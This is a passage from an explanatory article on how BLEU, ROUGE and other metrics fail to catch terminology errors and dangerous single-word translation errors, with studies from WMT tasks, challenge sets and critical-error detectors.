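LLMs can now write extra references cheaply. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU agreed better with human preferences when it used more LLM-written references, especially from stronger models. That study covered answers to general instructions, where the aim is to find the more helpful answer. In translation, machine-written references could replace a bias towards literal human wording with a bias towards one model's wording.

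Even three professional translations do not cover everything a good translator might write. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, compared four LLMs' translations of 1,700 Buddhist passages in Pali with three established English translations. They measured how far each LLM version lay from the centre of the three human ones, using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. A panel of LLM judges then examined the outliers. Among versions 1.5 to 2 times as far from the centre as the human translations were on average, the panel judged about 80% to be valid variations and 7.9% to contain a major error. Beyond three times the average human distance, it found major errors in 51.6%. Distance from the human translations can therefore help reviewers decide what to read first.

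### Galen's medical Greek

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, compared metrics with expert judgement on difficult medical text. They took ten passages, averaging a little over 200 words, from each of two works by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. *On Mixtures* explains his theory of bodily qualities, and *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a book of recipes for medicines. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated all 20 passages, producing 60 translations.

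*On Mixtures* has two published English translations, and the researchers used both as references. The drug book had never appeared in English, so a specialist on the team wrote a single reference. At least two specialists then marked the errors in every translation using the MQM method, without knowing which model had produced it, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each translation started at 100 and lost points in proportion to its weighted errors per 100 words. Minor and major errors had the usual MQM weights, and a critical error counted for 25 points.

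The specialists gave ChatGPT's translation of one drug-book passage 95.7 out of 100 and Claude's 97.9. Their BLEU scores were 9.1 and 13.8, and by the common rule of thumb for BLEU, both translations would be unusable.

The same thing happened across the drug book. Excluding its three hardest passages, its average expert score was only 2.1 points below that of *On Mixtures*, but its average BLEU score was 47% lower. Part of this discrepancy comes from using a single reference translation. The researchers also suspect that the models had seen the published translations of *On Mixtures* in training and reproduced some of their wording.

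The next table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the expert scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line. METEOR is an overlap metric that also credits synonyms and shared word stems, BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, and COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics.

| Metric | All 60 translations | *On Mixtures* (30) | Drug book (30) |
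|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| chrF++ | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BLEURT | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

No metric distinguished the better translations of *On Mixtures* from the worse ones, because nearly all were good and differed little in quality. In the drug book, all three models failed on two passages full of rare ingredients, and these failures account for much of the correlation between the metrics and the experts' ratings. When the researchers compared only the order of the scores for this book, BERTScore and COMET still correlated significantly with the experts' ratings, while BLEU and ROUGE-L did not.

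The study is too small to settle which metric is best. The 95% confidence intervals for overall correlation are 0.22 to 0.63 for BLEU and 0.10 to 0.53 for ROUGE-L. All the passages come from one ancient author, and three translations of the same passage are not independent tests. The specialist who wrote the drug-book reference also helped mark the errors. These limitations don't affect the individual cases, which show that an excellent translation can score 9 on BLEU.

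### Do the penalties average out?

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues anticipated this objection in *BLEU* (2002). In their example, a system writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia", so BLEU penalises a good phrase. They replied that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a test set. BLEU treats all systems alike, so if the references come from translators with different styles, the penalties should cancel out when systems are compared. They also tried using a single reference for each news story, drawn at random from four translators, and the ranking of their three machine systems and two human translators did not change.

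The argument is easier to assess with the gap between two systems split into parts:

BLEU gap = effect of quality + effect of wording + chance

A larger test set reduces only chance. The effect of wording disappears only if both systems depart from the references to the same extent.

The defence holds up fairly well when systems write alike. In Yazdani and colleagues' test, paraphrasing lowered every system's BLEU score by 55% to 61% but did not change their order. The Galen study had similar results. Average BLEU scores over ten passages never reversed the experts' order of the three LLMs on either text, although they tied Claude with Gemini on *On Mixtures*. That agreement could easily be luck, because the study compared only three systems and the gaps between them were small.

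The defence fails when only one system rewords its output. TwoStream-SLT was the best of the four systems by every metric. If it alone had paraphrased its output, its BLEU score would have been 12.7, behind the other three systems' original output, including Signformer's at 14.8. Its ROUGE-L rank would have fallen from first to third. Averaging over 642 sentences does not remove the penalty, because it falls on nearly all of them.

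In the 2005 NIST evaluation, human judges ranked one Arabic–English entry first, and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped to choose and edit its wording, while the other six entries analysed were automatic systems built much like one another. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores across all seven entries, but 87% when this entry was excluded (R² = 0.87). Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a translation engine based on hand-written rules, compared with two statistical systems. They concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing successive versions of one system, or systems that work in similar ways, but should not be used to compare very different ones.

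Freitag and colleagues found the same bias among neural systems. They compared a basic system with two others that were also trained on additional German text and produced more natural German. Human raters gave these two 86.1 and 87.8 out of 100, and the basic system 84.5. BLEU with the original reference ranked the basic system first, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the raters, but only 0.2 points separated each system from the next.

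Today the question is whether BLEU treats LLMs and conventional translation engines alike. WMT's 2025 evaluation included both, and Lavie and colleagues report that BLEU put about 77% of pairs of systems in the same order as human raters, so it was still of some use when the two kinds were mixed. But the figure combines all pairs, many of which differ widely in quality, so it could hide a bias against LLMs when systems are of similar quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may have a different bias, towards systems that use quality scores to choose among their own drafts.

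Merx and colleagues' results make it more likely that overlap metrics are biased against freely worded translations. They compared translations that each model produced with and without being told about the audience, and changed nothing else. The better-adapted translations had lower chrF++ scores, even when averaged over hundreds of items. An LLM that adapts its wording to patients could score lower than a conventional translation engine for the same reason.

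A developer can check whether wording affects how two systems rank by having linguists paraphrase the references for a sample of the test set and scoring both systems again. If the order changes, at least part of the original gap came from wording, and people need to compare the translations directly.

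## What happens when the exact technical term matters

Technical terms leave a translator less freedom than ordinary prose does. Many companies and public bodies keep a glossary that pairs each source term with an approved translation. Some glossaries are only a guide, but others allow a single form for reasons of trademark, safety or usability, as Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*. Any other wording is then an error. Exact matching suits such terms if the reference translation follows the glossary. But BLEU and ROUGE do not distinguish terms from other words, so a wrong term lowers the score no more than any other wrong word in the same position.

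Suppose the reference is "call the doctor if the patient develops hypoglycaemia during the night". Hypoglycaemia is low blood sugar, and hyperglycaemia is high blood sugar. Each of these invented candidates changes one thing:

| Change | Candidate's wording | Safe? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | has hypoglycaemia | Yes | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| American spelling | develops hypoglycemia | Yes | 0.70 | 0.91 |
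| Accepted synonym | develops low blood sugar | Yes | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Wrong term | develops hyperglycaemia | No | 0.70 | 0.91 |

"Hyperglycaemia" names the opposite condition to the correct term, "hypoglycaemia", yet it scores the same as two harmless changes and higher than the accepted synonym. The character-based metric chrF also penalises this error only lightly, because the two words share "hyp" and "glycaemia", which make up 12 of the 14 letters in "hyperglycaemia".

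*On the Evaluation of Machine Translation for Terminology Consistency* (Alam, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from COVID-19 research. The English sentence lists a dry cough among the symptoms of MERS, another coronavirus disease. One Spanish translation has "tos seca" (dry cough) and the other has only "tos" (cough). With sacreBLEU's default tokeniser, the first has a BLEU-4 of 0.76 and the second 0.69. The first falls 0.24 short of a perfect score of 1 because of harmless differences from the reference, such as "mostró" instead of "demostró" for "showed". Leaving out "dry" lowers the score by only another 0.07.

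### Counting the terms

Alam and colleagues proposed three measures to use alongside a general score. The simplest is exact-match term accuracy:

Term accuracy = source terms whose required translation appears in the candidate / all glossary terms in the source

The MERS sentence contains four glossary terms: "fever", "cough", "dry cough" and "symptom". The first translation has all four, which gives a term accuracy of 100%, and the second has three, which gives 75%. In the hypoglycaemia example, term accuracy is 100% for the candidate with "has" and 0% for the other three. The wrong term should score 0%, but the synonym and the American spelling also score 0% unless the glossary lists them.

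Term accuracy ignores where the term appears. If the required term were "hypoglycaemia", the sentence "Call the doctor if the patient develops hyperglycaemia during the night hypoglycaemia" would get full marks. To test this, Alam and colleagues took an English–French system's output and added every missing term to the end of its sentence. Term accuracy rose from 82.2% to 100%, and BLEU rose slightly, from 46.24 to 46.40.

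Their second measure, window overlap, checks the words around each matched term. It takes the nearest two or three words on either side, ignoring punctuation and common words such as "the", and counts how many appear in both the candidate and the reference. With two words on either side, the sentence with "hypoglycaemia" added at the end shares only "night" with the reference's window.

The third measure, TERm, is a version of translation edit rate that counts edits to the reference's term words twice. Researchers usually report 1 − TERm, so that higher is better. Under TERm, "hyperglycaemia" counts as two edits and "has" counts as one. But "low blood sugar" counts as four, two for replacing the term and two for the extra words, so this safe synonym still scores worse than "hyperglycaemia", which is a dangerous error.

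Adding the terms lowered both measures slightly, window overlap from 60.1 to 57.2 and 1 − TERm from 61.1 to 60.7.

In a small check, bilingual speakers judged whether one given term was correct in each of 90 French and 192 Russian translations. BLEU and TERm scores did not visibly differ between translations with a correct term and those with a wrong or missing one, but window overlap was clearly higher when the term was correct.

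BLEU and term accuracy can also rank systems differently. Among the English–Khmer systems in WMT's 2020 evaluation, one had a BLEU score of 35.5 and used 39% of the required terms, while another scored 19.6 and used 66%. The entrants had not seen the glossary, so the second system may have used the same vocabulary by chance. A fairer comparison is between two English–Latvian systems, one of which received the glossary terms as part of its input. Its term accuracy was 85%, against 59% for the other, but its BLEU score was 1.7 points lower.

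### Terms that change their endings

Exact matching works poorly in languages where a word's ending depends on its role in the sentence. The instructions for the 2026 terminology task (WMT, 2026) include a Polish sample about car engines, with a glossary that translates "camshaft" as "wał rozrządu". The sample translation uses "wału rozrządu" twice and "wale rozrządu" once because the grammar requires those forms, so a search for the glossary form finds none of them.

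Lemmatised term accuracy solves this by reducing every word to its dictionary form, or lemma, before looking for a match. All three Polish uses then count. But a wrong ending also counts as correct, even if it makes the sentence ungrammatical or changes its meaning. WMT therefore added a separate check in 2026 of whether terms fit the grammar of their sentences. BLEU, by contrast, counts a word with the wrong ending as entirely wrong.

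Window overlap has the same difficulty with the words around the term. *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods* (Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen, 2026) omits the metric from its study of Finnish because the available program does not lemmatise those words.

### One term, several translations

A patient who reads "anticoagulant" in one paragraph and "blood thinner" in the next may think they are two different medicines. BLEU compares each sentence with its own reference and doesn't check whether the translation uses the same term across sentences. Consistency scores do check this, but researchers define them in several ways.

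Suppose a source term occurs four times and the system translates it as "anticoagulant", "anticoagulant", "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant". One kind of score is the share of uses that match the most frequent translation, which is 3/4, or 75%. Another is the share of successive pairs that agree, which is 1/3, or 33%. Neither score depends on whether the translation is correct, so a system that wrote "antibiotic" all four times would score 100% on both.

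*CoTERM* (Hazem and Kageura, 2026) measures consistency starting from a concentration index, which adds up the squared share of each translation of a term. If a term is translated one way 75% of the time and another way 25% of the time, the index is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. *CoTERM* combines consistency with closeness to one or more reference translations. Hazem and Kageura found that the best systems on standard metrics were not necessarily the best at translating terms.

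Consistent terminology is not always better, however. Dahan and colleagues studied English–French translations of research papers and conference talks about language technology. For 34% of concepts in the papers, human translators used more French forms than there were English forms. One translated sentence uses both "parole rapportée" and "discours rapporté" for "reported speech", and both are correct. When the researchers measured how often each use of a term matched its first translation, the human version of the papers scored 86.7%, lower than three of the four language models they tested. In the talks, the human version was the most consistent.

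The models' ranking also depended on the formula. Llama came first for the papers when the score compared each use of a term with the first or previous use, but EuroLLM-9B came first when the translation also had to match the glossary.

Medical writers also vary their terms. *TermJudge* (2026) cites a document that alternates between "percutaneous nephrolithotomy", an operation to remove kidney stones, and its abbreviation, PNL. A French translation that spells out the full term every time is consistent but loses a distinction the author made. In another case, a system translated "treatment" as "traitement" throughout, while the glossary gave "thérapeutique", so the usual French word would count as an error every time it appeared.

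### How well term scores match human judgement

Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues put 100 English sentences through five translation systems, and three human experts judged all 500 Finnish results. Eighteen sentences contained invented brand names, and the rest came from glossaries of government and building terms. For each translation, the experts recorded whether the terms were correctly applied. The researchers then compared the number of experts who approved the terms, from zero to three, with each automatic score. They used tau-b, a form of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

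| Automatic score | Kendall's tau-b with human judgement of correct terms |
|---|---|
| 1 − TERm | 0.143 |
| chrF2 (the usual form of chrF) | 0.177 |
| Term accuracy | 0.195 |
| COMET | 0.322 |
| LLM judge | 0.514 |

Term accuracy performed barely better than chrF2, which does not account for terms, and TERm performed worse. COMET, a learned metric for general quality, outperformed all three. The researchers left out BLEU, following published advice on evaluation.

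Term accuracy performed poorly partly because two of the five systems were almost certain to score well on it. They used constrained decoding, which forces the required term into the translation at the most probable position. The sentence then gets full term accuracy even if the term is in the wrong place or repeats something the sentence already conveys. For instance, one glossary entry is "presenting official of the Government", where "presenting official" would often be enough in context. The experts judged terms correct more often in the output of two systems that could adapt or ignore the glossary. Term accuracy penalises those systems even when they are right to reject an entry.

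The researchers advise caution with the table's figures because the experts agreed only moderately about which terms were correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.58 to 0.61. It was only 0.27 to 0.38 for whether a misused term had corrupted the meaning.

The LLM judge agreed poorly with the experts about which translations had missing terms, with a kappa of 0.12 to 0.17. But it never approved the terms in a translation when all three experts had rejected them. That is encouraging for a safety check, though the test was small and contained no medical text.

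*TermJudge* describes a metric that combines a glossary with an LLM, and tests it on 50 biomedical documents translated from English into French. The metric accepts any term that matches the glossary. If a term does not match, the LLM decides whether the mismatch is an error and, if not, whether the document justifies the variation. For terms outside the glossary, the metric uses the translation system's own most frequent translation as the standard, once the LLM has checked it. The human scores came from MQM annotations and counted only errors that involved a term.

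The metric agreed with those scores better than glossary matching did in ranking whole systems. Its soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how clearly each pair of systems differs, was 0.84, compared with 0.72 to 0.73 for glossary matching and about 0.59 for chance. For single segments, it led by only about one percentage point (0.61 against 0.60).

The LLM can also approve a term that no specialist would use. In a separate test on geoscience papers, it accepted 40 of 65 invented literal translations as correct. It described one made-up French phrase as an established term.

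In the biomedical data, errors affected about 22% of the translated terms, but annotators labelled the error "terminology" in only a fifth of those terms. They put the other errors under accuracy, grammar or style, so a count of terminology errors alone would miss most of the problems with terms.

### What the WMT terminology tasks found

WMT ran a shared task on terminology in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The first covered medical text, including text about COVID-19. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks. One used single sentences from software documentation, translated from English into German, Russian and Spanish, usually with one or two glossary terms each. The other used long extracts from the annual reports of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, translated between English and Chinese, with glossaries of up to 1,000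 entries.

Each system translated the text three times: with no glossary, with the proper glossary, and with a list of ordinary words from the source and their translations in the reference. The random list shows how much of a gain comes from seeing part of the reference and how much from having the right terms. These are the averages for three of the best systems on the software sentences:

| System | chrF++, no glossary | chrF++, random words | chrF++, proper glossary | Term accuracy, random words | Term accuracy, proper glossary |
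|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 49.2% | 99.1% |
| duterm | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 46.6% | 98.2% |
| Erlendur | 62.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 44.4% | 92.9% |

For each system, the random words raised chrF++ by more than half as much as the proper glossary did, but about half the terms were still wrong. A higher overlap score is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the right terminology.

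The strongest systems exceeded 97% term accuracy on single sentences, so this test no longer separates them well. For a later system, Di Rosa (2026, *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization*) made the glossary instructions stricter and then gave the model that reviews the translation more time to reason. Term accuracy rose from 93.9% to 97.5% and then to 99.4%, while BLEU stayed at 52.8 and then rose to 52.9. The three test sets contain about 1,600 glossary terms in 1,500 sentences, so the first improvement corrected fewer than 60 terms. That is too few to affect BLEU, which counts every word, although any one of them might matter to a reader.

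Documents were harder. With the proper glossary, the four teams' systems averaged between 73% and 84% accuracy on the financial reports. One system scored 97% into Chinese and 62% into English. The scoring rule for documents was more lenient about where terms appeared. For each term, it divided the number of times an approved translation appeared by the number of times the source term appeared, and capped the result at 1. A system could therefore leave a term out of one paragraph, use it once too often in another, and still get full marks.

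Semenov and colleagues also compared how the measures ranked systems on the software sentences. BLEU and chrF++ agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81. Term accuracy agreed less with either measure, with a tau of 0.39 for chrF++ and 0.22 for BLEU, the latter not statistically significant. The organisers saw little sign that most systems had to sacrifice general quality to use the right terms, but a good score for one did not guarantee a good score for the other. The system laniqo had the highest term accuracy, at 99.3%, but its chrF++ score was nine points below o3-term-guide's. The task had no human ratings of terms, so these figures show only how far the automatic measures agree with each other.

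The 2026 task dropped single sentences and tested only documents. Its first track covered engineering texts from Spanish into Basque, and engineering and medical texts from English into Polish. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the official results for the eight systems with the highest term success out of 22. These systems used 93.4% to 95.7% of the required terms and scored 73.1 to 75.6 on chrF++. The term scores are much higher than those for the 2025 documents, but the languages, subjects and scoring method had all changed. The Polish figures combine medicine with engineering, so they do not show how well the systems handled medical terms alone.

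The human reference had a term success of 96.4%, and 93.6% in Polish, where five of the eight systems scored higher. Some of the difference comes from glossaries that give two source terms the same translation. The 2026 glossary translates both "boot lid" and "trunk lid" as "klapa bagażnika", so a system that follows it must translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" by repeating the same Polish phrase, which an editor would probably change. CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference, scored a version with two different phrases 0.13 higher, although that version used the required term only once. When scores are this high, a few extra points of term success may mean only that a system follows the glossary more literally than a good translator would.

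## What happens when one wrong word is dangerous

A glossary check covers only the terms on its list, and many dangerous errors involve words that glossaries don't contain, such as "not", "left" or a number. BLEU and ROUGE give these words no special weight either, because a word's influence on the score depends on how often it occurs, not on how dangerous an error in it would be.

Take this invented instruction of 25 words:

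- Reference: before keyhole surgery on the left knee the patient should take 50 mg of hydroxyzine at bedtime and must not eat breakfast the next morning

Each candidate in the table makes one change to the sentence. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, and hydralazine treats high blood pressure. "The" occurs three times and accounts for 12% of the possible single-word matches, while "left", "50" and "not" account for 4% each.

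| Change | Candidate's wording | Safe? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless synonym | the person should take | Yes | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Wrong side | the right knee | No | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Wrong number | 500 mg | No | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Wrong unit | 50 g | No | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Wrong drug | hydralazine | No | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Dropped negation | must eat breakfast | No | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Invented content | adds "unless they feel hungry" at the end | No | 0.85 | 0.93 |
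| Omitted warning | stops after "at bedtime" | No | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The harmless synonym and the four dangerous substitutions have identical scores. Dropping "not" lowers BLEU by the same amount, to two decimal places, and lowers ROUGE-L by less. A candidate with two harmless synonyms, far enough apart that no 4-gram contains both, would have a BLEU-4 of 0.77, lower than six of the seven dangerous versions.

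The translation that omits the warning scores lowest because it is eight words short, which triggers BLEU's brevity penalty. That penalty nearly disappears in a larger test set. Among 1,000 otherwise perfect sentences of this length, the eight missing words lower the score by about 0.03 points out of 100.

### What one substituted word costs

A 25-word sentence contains 25 single words, 24 bigrams, 23 trigrams and 22 4-grams. A word with at least three others on each side belongs to one of the single words, two of the bigrams, three of the trigrams and four of the 4-grams. If the rest of the sentence matches the reference, replacing that word leaves these precisions:

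p₁ = 24/25 = 0.960

p₂ = 22/24 = 0.917

p₃ = 20/23 = 0.870

p₄ = 18/22 = 0.818

BLEU-4 = (0.960 × 0.917 × 0.870 × 0.818)^(1/4) = 0.89

Replacing one word in the middle of the sentence lowers the BLEU score from 100 to 89 on the 100-point scale. Replacing the first or last word lowers it only to 96, because that word belongs to only one n-gram of each length. A wrong dose at the end of a sentence therefore lowers the score less than half as much as one in the middle.

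If the sentence is in a test set with 999 others of the same length, all of which match their references, BLEU pools the counts and the precisions become 24,999/25,000, 23,998/24,000, 22,997/23,000 and 21,996/22,000. The score is 99.989, a loss of about 0.01 points. Papers usually report BLEU to one decimal place, so even four such errors would leave the printed score at 100.0.

Real systems score much lower than 100, but the result is similar. Suppose the test set has precisions of 60%, 36%, 24% and 16%, which give a BLEU score of 30. If the same ten n-grams no longer match, the score falls by about 0.015 points. ROUGE-L, averaged over the 1,000 near-perfect sentences, would fall by only 0.004 points out of 100.

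In the near-perfect test set, BLEU would fall by one point, the difference that counts as real under the rule of thumb, after about 92 word substitutions, each in a different sentence. At that point, more than 9% of the sentences could name the wrong drug or the wrong knee. If a system had a BLEU score of 30, a new version could gain one point from better wording, introduce 20 dangerous substitutions, and still score about 0.7 points higher than the old one.

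### Planting one error at a time

Because averages hide single errors, researchers also test metrics on pairs of translations, one of which contains a deliberate error. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) started from English translations of sentences in ten languages, mostly by Google Translate, and made one controlled change to each. They gave a metric credit only if it scored the original above the altered version, so a tie counted as a failure. These are the percentages of pairs that each metric put in the right order:

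| Planted error | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | chrF | COMET | BLEURT-20 | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 65.4 | 57.7 | 83.8 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 83.7 |
| Negation added or removed | 91.3 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 83.7 |
| Wrong name | 90.5 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| Wrong number | 89.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 | 80.4 | 98.7 | 53.2 |
| All critical errors | 80.3 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 84.5 |

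The last three columns are learned metrics. COMET-QE compares the translation with the source and uses no reference.

One example in *DEMETR* changes "relieve the pain" to "relieve the pleasure". If the reference had "discomfort" instead of "pain", BLEU would give both versions the same score. This helps explain why BLEU did worst on opposites and better on numbers, which translators have less freedom to reword.

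Its result for negation probably overstates its performance, because most of those tests added a negation, such as "didn't". Few removed one, as happens when a translation drops the "not" from a warning.

Learned metrics did better overall, but some had serious weaknesses. In about a fifth of the pairs, COMET scored the translation with the wrong number at least as high as the correct one. COMET-QE did little better than chance on numbers and failed on about one negation in six. It also did no better than chance at telling a proper translation from an unrelated sentence, a test on which BLEU made no errors.

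A metric can put a pair in the right order and still penalise the error very lightly. Karpinska and colleagues measured this by dividing the fall in score by the fall for an empty translation:

Sensitivity = (score of original − score with error) / (score of original − score of empty translation)

BERTScore scored the translation with the wrong number lower in 98.9% of pairs. But its sensitivity to a wrong number was only 0.044, compared with 0.33 for lowercasing the whole sentence. Across the learned metrics, sensitivity ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 for a wrong number and from 0.086 to 0.72 for a word repeated four times.

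### Errors hidden in familiar wording

The two translations in each *DEMETR* pair are identical apart from the error. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a harder test, in which the good translation often differs more from the reference than the incorrect one does. It has 36,476 examples across 146 language pairs, and each example contains a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one.

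In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". A correct translation reads "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though". An incorrect one copies the reference but replaces "Madonna" with "Garza". BLEU gives the incorrect translation a higher score.

Units can cause the same difficulty. Where a reference describes a section "100 feet wide", the good translation converts this to 30.5 metres, while the wrong one says "100 metres" and matches the reference's number. In another example, the reference is "I hated every bit of school!" BLEU gives the same score whether a candidate replaces "hated" with "loathed" or with its opposite, "loved".

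Amrhein and colleagues reported a form of Kendall's tau that counts ties as wrong. The table converts their averages into the percentage of pairs in the right order:

| Type of error | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 87 | 82 | 67 | 45 |
| Omitted content | 72 | 89 | 90 | 77 |
| Wrong numbers, names, dates or units, and nonsense words | 29 | 43 | 73 | 86 |
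| All mistranslations | 35 | 57 | 77 | 79 |

The MetricX column is for the largest version trained on MQM ratings. BLEU's 29% is far worse than chance, although the test was designed to be hard for it. The figure shows how easily a close copy of the reference with one wrong fact can outscore a correct paraphrase. It does not mean that BLEU misses 71% of wrong numbers in ordinary test sets.

BLEU did best on added content, where the incorrect translation contained a phrase found in neither the source nor the reference. The extra words matched nothing in the reference, so they lowered BLEU's precision. The version of MetricX in the table often gave a higher score to the translation with the extra phrase. Amrhein and colleagues recommended combining metrics with different strengths and relying less on overlap with the reference.

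### The WMT challenge sets

WMT invites researchers to submit challenge sets, collections of examples meant to expose weaknesses in metrics. The 2024 sets covered biomedical text, African languages, more than a hundred linguistic features, and faulty output such as empty or mixed-language translations. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) concluded that developers need to test metrics on such varied material to avoid unexpected behaviour.

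Annotators marked some errors in the English–Spanish data as critical, but the organisers counted these as major errors, as Zouhar and colleagues did in their biomedical study. A metric that penalised a reversed warning more heavily than an ordinary major error could therefore agree less well with the human scores.

Challenge sets in 2025 showed that automatic evaluators could still give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. Lavie and colleagues also report systematic gender bias and unstable scores for poor or unusual output. In a separate task, automatic evaluators marked each error and graded it as minor or major, and they still performed much worse than human annotators.

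BLEU shares all the weaknesses described here except one. With a proper reference, it gives a low score to fluent but unrelated text. An invented sentence in an otherwise faithful translation is harder to detect, because it has little effect on the score for a whole test set.

WMT's *Task description* for 2026 adds a task in which systems must identify error-free segments. A hospital needs to know nearly the same thing before it hands out a translation without further review.

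### Critical error detection

Another approach is to check whether a translation contains a critical error instead of scoring its quality. A critical error detector takes the source and the translation and outputs yes or no. It doesn't need a reference translation, so it can check new text. *Practical Perspectives on Black-Box Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation* notes that a continuous quality score can be hard to interpret in practice, while a yes-or-no label identifies the translations that most need human review.

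WMT introduced a data set for this task in 2021. It defined five kinds of critical error:

- toxic language that is not in the source
- missing or changed health and safety information
- wrong names
- wrong numbers, dates or units
- reversed negation or sentiment

WMT's *Critical error categories and examples* includes a translation that turns "Don't buy this product!" into "Do buy this product!" An error can also be critical without a missing "not", as when "possibly" becomes "with certainty". A left–right swap has no category of its own, but in a surgical instruction it could count as a safety error.

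The 2021 English–German data came from Wikipedia comments and included about 8,000 sentence pairs for training. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. About 28% of the training pairs contained a critical error, compared with 5.7% of the 155,511 training pairs in the 2022 set.

In *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) created a third set from recent British government guidance and posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They translated English sentences into German with the commercial system DeepL and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert one error each into half of the translations. The 1,000 test pairs contain 100 errors of each of five kinds, and people checked the labels.

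GPT-4o also rated each test pair from 1 to 5 for severity, for how far its meaning departed from the source, and for how subtle the error was. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a risk score:

Risk = 0.6 × severity + 0.4 × departure in meaning

Unlike BLEU, this formula accounts for the consequences of errors, although its ratings come from a language model rather than from observed harm. Severity was largely unrelated to how obvious an error was, so reviewers cannot assume that the worst errors will be the easiest to see.

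### How to score a detector

Simple accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. In the 2022 development set, which researchers use for testing, 951 of the 17,280 translations had a critical error. A program that labelled every translation "OK" would be right 94.5% of the time but miss every critical error.

Researchers therefore report F1 for the error class, which is high only if a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

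MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors caught, FN the errors missed, FP the false alarms and TN the correct translations left unflagged. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and random labelling gives about 0.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested several models on all three data sets. "Fine-tuned" models had further training on labelled examples, while "untrained" here means that the model received only an instruction. XLM-R is an older and smaller kind of language model. These are the MCC scores:

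| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The high scores on SynCED-EnDe call for some caution. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and language models checked the labels before people did, so the set may favour errors that such models recognise easily. Llama scored just as well as GPT-4o, so the result does not depend only on GPT-4o recognising its own work. But a single error inserted into a good translation may be easier to find than the errors translation systems make themselves. The SynCED-EnDe paper acknowledges that some of its errors may not be typical.

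Training made a large difference on the 2022 data. The models may have learned to recognise critical errors in general, or they may have learned patterns specific to that data set. The fine-tuned models' much lower scores on the 2021 data suggest the second explanation, but Chopra and colleagues attribute those scores to subtler changes of meaning in the 2021 data. In their earlier paper, they also suspected inconsistent labelling. If the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would score below 1.

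On the 2021 data, GPT-4o-mini had an MCC of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.65 for errors. On 1,000 sentences, 280 of them with critical errors, a detector would get about these scores if it caught 190 errors, missed 90 and raised 115 false alarms. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones that now exist may do better.

Hospitals may want to run a detector on their own computers to keep patient records private. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a laptop. Those with about 0.6 billion parameters missed too many wrong names and numbers, while those with one billion or more did better. A small private detector could therefore be weakest on drug names and doses.

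The value of a detector also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a hospital's translations are better than the 2021 comments, and only 10 sentences in 1,000 contain a critical error. With the same rates of detection and false alarms as above, the detector would flag about 165 sentences, seven of which would contain critical errors. A reviewer would have far less to read, but the other three dangerous sentences would still reach patients.

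## How far BLEU agrees with human judges on general text

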